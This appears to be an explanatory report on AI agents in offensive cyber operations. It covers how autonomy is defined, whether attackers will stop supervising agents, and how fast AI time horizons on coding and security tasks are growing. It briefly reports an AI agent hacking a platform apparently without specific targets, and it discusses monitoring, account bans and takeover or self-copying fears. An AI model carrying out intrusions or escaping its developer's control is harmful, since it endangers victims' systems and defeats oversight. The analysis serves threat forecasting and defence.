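# AI autonomy in cyberattacks: how fast it is growing, whether human supervision will fall, and what to forecast

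## What it means for an AI system to carry out a cyberattack on its own

A cyberattack, or offensive cyber operation, is an attempt to enter, move through, steal from or damage computer systems without permission. The person who directs it is called the operator. For a long time people did nearly all the skilled work, such as studying the target, picking tools, typing commands and interpreting the results. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, can now do much of that work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) contrasts older security tools, each "a passive instrument to the human operator's intent", with agents that reason, change tactics and chain several steps together.

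News reports and research papers often call these systems autonomous, but they use the word to mean different things. For example, an agent may be able to break into a well-defended network without help and still wait for a person's approval before it tries.

### The stages of an intrusion

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides most attacks into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. The attacker studies the target, gets into a position to reach a weakness, uses the weakness to get in, and then does whatever the attack was for.

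The attacker chooses a target before any of this. In an untargeted attack, the attacker goes after as many devices or users as possible without caring who the victims are, since some will have a weakness. In a targeted attack, the attacker has a particular interest in one organisation or has been paid to attack it, and the preparation can take months.

The attacker next looks for a vulnerability, a weakness that may be a software flaw, a legitimate feature open to misuse, or a user's mistake, such as an easily guessed password. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw the vendor does not yet know about. Once someone discloses or patches the flaw, it becomes an n-day, which still endangers every machine without the fix.

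The first machine an attacker breaks into may hold nothing of value, so the attacker moves to others in the same network (lateral movement) and tries to gain wider permissions on the way. An administrator's account is especially useful because it gives access to other systems. Finally, the attacker copies data, alters records (for instance, to create payments into their own bank account) or disrupts the victim's business. Some attackers then remove the evidence and leave, while others keep a way back in to use themselves or sell.

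MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, divides an attack more finely, into 14 attacker goals from reconnaissance to impact. The steps in both lists can recur. As the NCSC explains, a persistent attacker may repeat the stages, and has to survey each newly captured machine.

This is why completing a whole intrusion is much harder for an AI system than completing any one stage. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each of five stages, and one try at each, gets through all five only 59% of the time. Retries raise that figure, though a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders.

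### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as planning, acting, reflecting and improving. The model writes a plan and requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result, and the model reads the result and revises the plan. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, gives up or reaches a set limit.

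That allowance is usually a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during one attempt, measured in the word fragments (tokens) that models process. Testers may also cap the number of turns, the time or the money, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. The choice of cap can change the result substantially. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, tested models released before and during November 2025. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The scaffold also mattered, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text in view at once. AISI added a tool that let the models keep track of more of their history within that limit.

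Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In an invented example, if going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds four points, the next four take another 20 million tokens and the four after that another 40 million. Each gain is more expensive than the last, but the sums were small. The average run at 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10, and no run cost as much as $60.

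AISI's samples were too small to establish exact success rates, and much stronger models have appeared since. The result still affects how to interpret any test of this kind, because a model that fails within a tester's budget may succeed with a larger one. An attacker who expects a large payoff has reason to spend more than a tester would.

Automated cyberattacks are older than language models. Worms such as Melissa were already spreading themselves between computers in 1999. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines spent almost ten hours finding and patching flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, according to *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

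Today's systems can adapt to more of what they find than earlier ones could. A worm repeats the method its author gave it. The 2016 machines worked on unfamiliar code, but inside a specially built testbed and under the rules of one game. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts earlier agents, which relied on predefined rules, with agents built on language models, which can move between scenarios without extensive retraining. When such an agent meets an unexpected system during an operation, it can read about the system, try something and change course.

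Some researchers call a system autonomous only if it adapts its actions in situations that its designers never explicitly programmed. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes this distinction from robotics, where a system that only carries out predefined tasks is called automated. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. By this standard, a worm is automated no matter how far it spreads without help.

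### Three things people call autonomy

Even among systems that adapt, "autonomous" can refer to ability, to labour or to decisions.

Ability means how hard a task the AI can finish alone. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Ability depends on the model, its scaffold and its budget, and testers can measure it without a real attack.

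Labour is the share of an operation's work that the AI does. It depends on the operation, because two groups can give the same agent very different amounts to do.

The operator supervises by choosing, approving and correcting while the AI carries out the attack. The fewer of these decisions the operator keeps, the more autonomous the AI is in this sense.

An AI agent can do most of the work in a cyberattack while a person makes all the important decisions. Suppose an operator wants the customer records of a freight company. An agent spends 18 hours studying the company's systems, finding a weakness, getting in, moving between machines and sorting through files. The operator spends two hours on the job, so the agent does 90% of the work by time. But the operator makes all five important decisions: picking the company, approving the attempt to get in after reading the agent's findings, authorising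 the move to a more sensitive machine, choosing which records to copy, and deciding when to leave.

Now suppose the operator spends 12 minutes typing in the goal, names the company and the records, and goes to bed. The agent and its abilities, the network and the 18 hours of work are all the same. The agent's share of the work rises only from 90% to about 99%, but the operator's important decisions drop from five to two (which company and which records), both made before the agent starts.

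The agent's share of the work also depends on what is counted. If the agent in the supervised version issued 3,980 commands and the operator sent 20 messages, the agent took 99.5% of the actions, even though a person made every important decision. It is hard to judge supervision from such a percentage without knowing who made the decisions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), for example, put the AI's share of tactical work at 80 to 90 percent in a real campaign whose operators still chose the targets and approved the critical steps.

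Many published scales of autonomy combine these properties. Lazer and colleagues give five levels, from a model that answers single requests to one that plans, acts and learns continuously. Their fourth level, a system that plans, acts and reflects "with little oversight", describes both ability and supervision. The freight company's supervised intruder is hard to place on such a scale because it is highly able but closely supervised.

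*Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents another scale of autonomy, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. AI starts as a tool under full human control, then becomes a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that drives the interaction while a person gives guidance. Morris and colleagues suggest that higher levels come with greater capability. This is plausible as a tendency, because people can't usefully hand a job to a system that can't do it, but they may not hand over a job as soon as a system can do it.

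*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, avoids the problem by giving each system two ratings, one for its technical capability and one for how much autonomy the organisation allows it. The organisation considers the capability rating when deciding how much autonomy to allow, but that rating doesn't settle the decision. The framework is written for lawful businesses, but the same separation applies to attackers.

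It also helps settle some arguments about products. XBOW is an AI system for penetration testing, which means attacking systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses. Its maker called it fully autonomous and said it required no human input. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for Alias Robotics and helps develop a similar system, concluded that XBOW was only semi-autonomous, because the company's security team had reviewed its reports before sending them to HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of software flaws. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, since the company was describing how XBOW found the flaws, while Mayoral-Vilches was describing who checked them and decided to submit them.

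*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) rated 39 of 47 offensive systems (83%) at Level 3, its term for high autonomy, and found that offensive systems largely operate without human approval. Most of the 35 defensive systems in the survey fell below that level, and defensive systems were considerably more likely to keep a human checkpoint. But the offensive agents often worked in sandboxes, closed test environments where mistakes harm nobody and don't put anyone at risk of arrest, so researchers had little reason to approve each step. Although the 83% is good evidence of how researchers build offensive agents, it is therefore weak evidence of how much criminals or intelligence services would delegate.

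### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe how much supervision an operator keeps:

- **Human in the loop:** a person approves each step before the agent takes it.
- **Human on the loop:** the agent goes ahead by default, while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** a person sets the goal only, and the agent does the rest.

A "step" here must mean a consequential one, since nobody approves thousands of commands one at a time. In the freight company case, the operator who made all five decisions was in the loop, and the one who went to bed was out of it. An operator who let the agent run but kept its activity log open, ready to shut the agent down, would have been on the loop. One operation can also mix these arrangements. For example, an operator might let the agent survey a target unattended but insist on approving the attempt to break in.

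Mayoral-Vilches defines "human in the loop" more broadly, to include any point at which a person could exercise a veto, even if the review happens some time after the work. By that definition, the operator with the open log is also in the loop. Because definitions differ, reports of real attacks can be ambiguous. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports an intrusion without a human in the loop at any stage, which might mean that nobody could have intervened, or only that nobody had to approve anything.

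Formal approval can also give an operator little control. An operator who reads a one-line summary of four hours' work and approves it within seconds is formally in the loop, but the agent has in effect made the decision by choosing what to put in the summary. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* raises a related concern that the growing habit of offloading work to AI leaves critical decisions to the system, even though some frameworks provide for human involvement. A person monitoring an agent also can't follow all its activity when it works on dozens of targets at once.

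### Whose oversight

In most writing about AI safety, "human oversight" means that responsible people control an AI system to prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines AI agents as systems that can act in the world "with limited human oversight". In the question of whether people will keep supervising AI-driven attacks, oversight means only attackers' supervision of their own tools. Such oversight protects nobody except perhaps the attacker, and it may make an intrusion more damaging if the operator catches the agent's mistakes.

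A developer's monitoring of its models is separate from the operators' supervision of an attack. A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for signs of misuse and close the accounts responsible. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators were approving their agents' steps while Anthropic, whose model they were using, was looking for this sort of activity. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and banned accounts as it identified them over the following ten days.

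An attacker's supervision of an agent and a developer's monitoring of it can each exist without the other. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can obtain and run, escapes the developer's monitoring entirely but can still approve every step by hand. Another attacker might leave an agent unattended on a commercial service whose staff are looking for abuse. In other incidents, the main issue is the developer's control of its own system. Otto mentions one from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, apparently without aiming at specific targets. Such an incident is evidence of what agents can do and how well their developers contain them, but it provides little evidence of how much criminals or spies choose to delegate.

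## Two views: supervision will soon be optional, or people will keep directing attacks

Security researchers broadly agree that AI agents will do a growing share of the work in cyberattacks, but disagree about whether operators will also let them make the decisions. Some expect operators to delegate everything except the goal, because supervising an agent will soon not be worth the effort (the delegation view). Others expect AI to help people do more while those people still choose targets, weigh risks and turn stolen access into money or intelligence (the leverage view).

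Few writers hold either view without qualification. Google, for example, has made some of the boldest statements for the delegation view, while the head of its red teams has given one of the better explanations of why some attackers will hold back from delegating.

### Why supervision might become optional

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, stated the delegation view bluntly in the title of a 2026 post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*. In September 2026 the group had still seen no fully autonomous, end-to-end attack on a real target, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two months later it reported exploit_agent, which turned newly published patches into attacks with no human in the loop, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Google expects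 such tools to improve and to need less human involvement, according to Matthews (2026) in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Google promotes the AI-based security products it sells alongside these warnings, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously.

The argument for delegation begins with how fast AI agents are improving. The time horizon of the best models has been doubling within months. If, hypothetically, agents can now finish tasks that take an expert four hours, and that length doubles every six months, in two years they will finish tasks that take 64 hours, or about eight working days.

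Small gains in reliability at each stage also compound over a whole intrusion. If an agent's chance of success at each of five stages rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of getting through all five rises from 59% to 90%. An operator whose main job is to rescue a stuck agent would then have little to do.

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes how human experts in penetration testing have gone from doing the work to operating an AI system, and are now moving towards supervising it. With PentestGPT, a 2023 system, the model gave advice while a person ran the commands and checked the results. With CAI, which Alias Robotics released in 2025, agents run the commands and adapt to the results themselves, and human oversight is optional.

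Mayoral-Vilches and several co-authors work for Alias Robotics, so they have a stake in this question. They don't predict that human supervisors will disappear, and they complain about exaggerated claims of full autonomy, but they doubt that people can supervise such systems well. They compare the supervisor's job to work in aviation and medicine, where people are responsible for taking over automated systems they rarely control directly. They also suggest that human intuition may not be good enough to supervise an agent that plans much faster than a person can. If they are right, attackers who review each step will catch fewer and fewer mistakes, so they will have less reason to make the agent wait for their approval.

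Skilled operators are also scarce. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, writes that the number of attacks a middling group could run was once limited by how many human operators it had. Fabian heads Google's red teams, which attack the company's own systems to test its defences. In ten hours, the operator in the freight company example could supervise five intrusions at two hours each or start 50 unsupervised ones at 12 minutes each. Even if the unsupervised intrusions succeeded only a fifth as often, they would produce twice as many successes.

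An operator's approval takes time as well as labour. An agent that needs approval at night may wait hours for it, and meanwhile defenders may notice the agent or fix the flaw it was about to use. According to Fabian, agents that have gained a foothold can often reach their goal before a human analyst has reviewed the alert. An operator who approves each move loses some of that speed advantage. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, predicts in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

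Speed is especially valuable against n-days, because fewer machines remain unpatched each day. Riley reports that Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use language models to exploit n-days than to search for zero-days. Attackers who do this can start sooner if they don't need someone awake to supervise.

Finally, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) expect scaffolding to make attacks "far more autonomous". The three, who are threat analysts at Anthropic, studied accounts that the company had banned for malicious activity. They concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out by how well they set up an agent to chain the stages of an attack together, which is called orchestration, rather than by technical skill. For example, the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign used about as many techniques as dozens of attackers whom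 the analysts rated as medium risk.

This matters for supervision because each new operator has to learn the skill, which can take years, while a scaffold is software that one person can write and many others can copy. Google's analysts make a similar point in a passage that Otto quotes. They think it highly likely that attackers will keep using such systems against organisations around the world, because of the "low barrier to entry" and "massive scaling potential".

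Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, apply the argument to governments. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argue that autonomous cyber-agents are a fundamentally new category of national security threat, according to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*. In an article for Just Security, a law and policy website, IAPS researchers write that states have "powerful incentives" to move towards highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, their term for AI systems that could carry out whole operations by themselves. They point out that the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 campaign automated most of its work even though using Anthropic's model risked exposure. Spies who will take that risk for a system that still needs their approval at critical steps may take a larger one for a system that doesn't.

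Under the delegation view, a person still decides that an attack should happen and roughly what it is for. The operator becomes more like a customer placing orders, possibly many at once.

### Why people might keep directing attacks

DeBolt (2026), in *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, argues that an agent matters as soon as it makes one part of an attack faster, cheaper or possible for a less skilled operator, so full autonomy is the wrong thing to worry about. DeBolt is president of Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company. Its analysts have found criminals using agents at stages of attacks from reconnaissance to data theft, but limited evidence of fully autonomous intrusions that succeed consistently. People still chose the targets and made the key decisions.

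DeBolt's article is sponsored content, and Intel 471 sells the kind of information about attackers that the article urges companies to collect. This is a reason to treat the article as a clear statement of the leverage view and to look elsewhere for proof. The company's interest doesn't obviously favour a low estimate of autonomy, though, since a more frightening estimate might attract just as many customers.

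To illustrate DeBolt's point, suppose the freight company intrusion would take a skilled person 20 hours by hand. With a supervised agent, the operator spends two hours on it, which saves 18 hours while leaving the operator in charge of every important decision. Leaving the agent unsupervised cuts the two hours to 12 minutes, which saves another 1 hour 48 minutes. For an operator with one target in mind, that extra saving is small, and it means losing control of the choices most likely to ruin the operation.

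The same figures have different implications for a gang with thousands of possible victims. Cutting its time per attack from two hours to 12 minutes lets it start ten times as many attacks, just as cutting it from 20 hours to two did. Complete autonomy therefore matters a lot to an attacker who is short of time, but less than leverage does to one who is short of worthwhile targets.

Automating the intrusion can also shift the shortage of time to later stages of the attack. Access to a network is worth nothing until someone sells it, demands a ransom or reads the files. Suppose a ransomware gang spends 30 hours of its members' time on each victim, 20 on the intrusion and ten on negotiating the ransom and laundering the payment. If an agent takes over the whole intrusion, the gang can handle three times as many victims. To handle more than that, it has to shorten the other ten hours, however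 good the agent becomes at breaking in. Agents may well learn to negotiate too, but a mistake there costs the gang money it has almost earned.

Operators also have to judge risks that depend on more than the network. Some victims can't pay, and attacking others will draw in police from several countries. A spy may leave a valuable file alone if taking it would reveal a year-long intrusion. An operator could write some of these preferences into the agent's goal, but many come up only when the agent finds something unexpected.

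Fabian writes that attackers who pursue particular targets hesitate to hand critical parts of an attack to unpredictable agents. An agent might make enough noise to alert the defenders, and the attacker could lose expensive tools or access that was hard to gain. Unrestricted agents currently do tend to be noisy, and Riley reports that the traces they leave make them easier to detect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more technical reason to keep a person involved. AI systems could help with many steps of an attack, but they could not "reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. In research settings, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors. In its forecast of the threat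 to 2027, the NCSC also expected skilled people to remain involved in advanced attacks. Models have improved a lot since both assessments, and further progress is more likely to weaken this part of the leverage view than the arguments about risk and money, which would still apply if agents were much better.

The leverage view also holds that familiar defences still work. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), several security specialists argue that existing methods can largely control the dangers of AI agents. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, criticises a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to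 12 months. Martin calls this "not a credible warning" because Amodei doesn't explain how the swarm would break in, persist or escape law enforcement.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins University and an executive at the security company SentinelOne, takes recent incidents seriously. But he objects to the idea that because an AI can hack, it will control everything.

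These specialists are mostly responding to fears about AI systems that escape their developers, and they say little about how closely a criminal will watch an agent. But Martin demands that anyone predicting an attack explain each step, and that demand applies equally to predictions of unsupervised crime. Someone who expects agents to run profitable attacks alone should be able to explain how the agents would get in, stay hidden and get paid.

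Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that Anthropic's most capable models couldn't copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need extremely expensive machines that exist essentially only in data centres. This argument applies less well to criminals, who can rent access to a strong model, or run a smaller open-weight one, without moving a model anywhere.

### What both sides accept

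Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "autonomous". Google announced that autonomous attacks had arrived, but it graded the threat as Stage 5, in which AI models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*). DeBolt's remark that people still choose the targets is compatible with that grading. An operator who picks a type of victim and then leaves the system running has, in a sense, both chosen the targets and stopped supervising.

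Both sides also accept that most of the danger comes from ordinary weaknesses. Matthews quotes Hultquist as saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and at a much larger scale. An advocate of the leverage view could say the same. Hultquist also concludes that defenders will need more automation, because people working by hand won't fix the known problems in time.

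Fabian comes closest to joining the two views by distinguishing between types of attacker. Ransomware gangs and initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access, care most about volume and speed. Fabian argues that losing some precision is worthwhile for them if attacks need far less labour. Attackers with one carefully chosen target have more to lose from a clumsy agent. This fits the arithmetic of the freight company example, and it suggests that supervision will fall first among criminals who attack almost anyone.

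Fabian admits that there is little concrete intelligence yet on what attackers are building, so the division is a prediction. It also leaves open how long the careful attackers would keep directing attacks themselves if agents became more reliable and harder to detect.

### Where they part, and what would settle it

The remaining disagreement is about how fast agents will improve, whether test results carry over to real networks, how much attackers delegate in practice, what they gain by delegating, and who has access to strong agents while defenders adapt. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, agents could become fully able to attack alone while most operators still supervise them.

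People on both sides expect ability to rise, so another doubling of the time horizon would not do much by itself to show who is right. Researchers often quote the horizon at a 50% success rate, and an operator who expects half of all attempts to fail has good reason to keep watching. A more useful measure would be the length of task that agents complete 95% or 99% of the time. If that length grows as fast as the 50% horizon, agents will soon need little human help, as the delegation view predicts. If it stays at an hour or two while the 50% horizon reaches weeks, careful attackers will still want a person supervising. Criminals who attack large numbers of targets might go without supervision anyway, since they lose little when an attempt fails.

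Tests may also overstate the agents' abilities. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND Corporation study, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) call for tests against people who are actively defending the network. Such tests are complex and expensive to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, but the authors think simpler tests are no longer enough for current agents.

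A test of this kind would be most informative about supervision if it compared agents working alone with the same agents under an experienced operator. If the two did equally well against alert defenders, the operator would be adding nothing, which would support the delegation view. Evidence for the leverage view would be operators often saving intrusions that the agent would have lost alone. A test without the comparison could show that agents fail on defended networks, but people might fail there too.

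Only real attacks can show how much attackers actually delegate to AI, and the cases that investigators see are a skewed sample. Noisy, unattended systems are easier to catch, so they may be overrepresented, and an operator who supervises a quiet agent may never appear in a report. Attackers' own accounts don't correct this bias, because some attackers exaggerate their use of AI to sell a service or build a reputation and others say nothing, as DeBolt warns.

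The best evidence would be records showing which decisions people made and which they left to the AI. The delegation view would be supported if investigators recovered operators' instructions from many separate groups and found that attacks succeeded after the operator gave only an initial goal. Records full of approvals, corrections and changes of target would support the leverage view. The AI's share of the commands would not distinguish these cases. It also matters whether the attacks succeeded, because some of the exploits that AI systems wrote for attackers did not work. Matthews reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked.

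To argue from incentives, a supporter of delegation has to show that unsupervised attacks earn more per hour of the operator's time, after counting lost tools, lost access and arrests. If gangs that stopped supervising earned more and their rivals copied them, that would be strong evidence for the delegation view. The leverage view would gain strong evidence if gangs tried full delegation and went back to approving steps. A rapid rise in break-ins with no matching rise in ransoms, thefts or stolen secrets would also favour the leverage view, because it would suggest that agents were breaking into more networks than people could exploit.

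Whether an operator can leave an agent unsupervised depends partly on access to the model. A commercial provider may close the operator's account in the middle of an unattended attack, a risk that an open-weight model avoids. In August 2026, Fabian expected open-weight models to match the best models of that time in cybersecurity between February and August 2027. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that, according to most assessments, China will match the new American models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already.

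The view that supervision will soon be optional would become more plausible if criminals used freely available models to complete whole intrusions unattended. Fully unattended attacks would remain rare for longer if they succeeded only with the few models that developers monitor closely.

Better defences could lead attackers to supervise their agents either less or more. When defenders respond within seconds, stopping to approve each step puts an operator at a disadvantage, which is a reason to let the agent run. But attackers also have a reason to keep watching the agent if defenders are good at spotting clumsy behaviour that a person could correct. Which effect is stronger depends on whether agents learn to avoid detection as well as act quickly. If defenders still caught unattended agents much more often than supervised ones after several more generations of models, that would strongly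 support the leverage view.

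## How fast AI ability at coding and security tasks is growing

AI agents are improving quickly, which strengthens the case for delegating whole attacks to them. In March 2025, the best models had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, they could complete tasks that take about a working week. Their ability at security tasks has grown at a similar pace, though researchers are more certain of that pace than of how long a task the best models can now complete.

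### How researchers measure a time horizon

Most AI tests give a percentage score, which is hard to interpret without knowing the test and stops rising once models can do every task in it. In March 2025, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

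METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, whom it hires and asks to finish each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Some tasks have no reliable human times, and for these METR often uses an expert's estimate.

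Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times. METR generally gives it the same instructions and tools as the people had, and sets a limit on tokens and time. To summarise the successes and failures, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the length of a task into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (log₂ H₅₀ − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human expert, H₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and s is the slope, which determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. The logarithms also make every doubling count equally, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to 16.

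Researchers can read other success rates off the same curve. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39. Each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds by s, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/s doublings shorter than the 50% horizon:

H₈₀ = H₅₀ / 2^(1.39 / s)

For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.6. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, and halving three hours 2.31 times gives an 80% horizon of about 36 minutes. On the same curve, the agent has a 65% chance of completing 90-minute tasks and a 35% chance of completing six-hour tasks.

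An operator who wants to leave an agent unattended may need a success rate much higher than 80%. On this agent's curve, the 95% horizon is six minutes and the 99% horizon is under a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. If they do, and the doubling time is four months, the hypothetical agent's successors would be able to complete three-hour tasks 95% of the time after about five doublings, or about 20 months.

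AI success rates fall more steeply with task length in some kinds of work than in others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes an MIT study in which workers judged how well AI did text-based tasks from their own jobs. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models succeeded at 50% of tasks that take a week, but they reached 70% only on tasks that take an hour. A 50% horizon alone can therefore be a poor guide to how much work someone could hand over to AI.

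To measure growth, researchers plot the horizon of the best model at each date and fit an exponential curve:

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m / d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every eight months and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four.

METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbolic curve, which eventually rises faster than any exponential, to data on models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejects curves that level off because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The exponential therefore describes growth so far but does not show when that growth might end.

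The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a skilled person, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The freight company's agent ran for 18 hours, but its time horizon should be compared with the 20 hours the job would take a skilled person. Trying a one-hour break-in at 1,000 companies counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because METR doesn't treat work as one long task if it splits easily into independent pieces.

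An agent's reliability can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results with the rest. An attacker who learned which kinds of task an agent always completes could leave those to it long before its average success rate was high, but would waste tokens by retrying the tasks it always fails.

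### The pace on software tasks

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizons of models released since 2019 had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, it revised its tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The choice of tasks noticeably affected the estimated doubling time. METR had increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but the doubling time shrank by a fifth even though most of the tasks stayed the same, so it is only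 a rough figure.

Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Models therefore found it much easier to progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

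By METR's figures, the best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. The easy stretch probably exaggerates growth measured from 2023 or 2024, but it doesn't explain growth since early 2025, because the best models were already past it.

METR updated its results again in November 2026, with new evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

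Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated the same rate from METR's earlier results and put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

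Reliability may not have kept up with every increase in the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the horizons in METR's data file, shows the 50% horizon doubling from about six hours for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. The 80% horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70.

If this pattern continued, it would support the leverage view. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes, and a difference between two models is too little evidence to outweigh the similar trends METR found across many models.

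### The pace on security tasks

Coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills, but attackers also have to find flaws that someone else overlooked. In mid-2025, software engineer Sean Peters tested whether AI was improving as fast at hacking as at coding. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), he combined five sets of tasks, ranging from commands that an expert types in about a second to competition problems that took the first successful team 25 hours.

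Three of the sets came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants attack prepared systems to find hidden text. Peters found that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. But the best models' horizon was only six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software.

Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that this work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus published a follow-up study in 2026, with 291 tasks and time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. Clark quotes its main results. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The newest commercial models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

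Britain's AISI has its own set of narrow tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and estimated the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter standard of 80% success and caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

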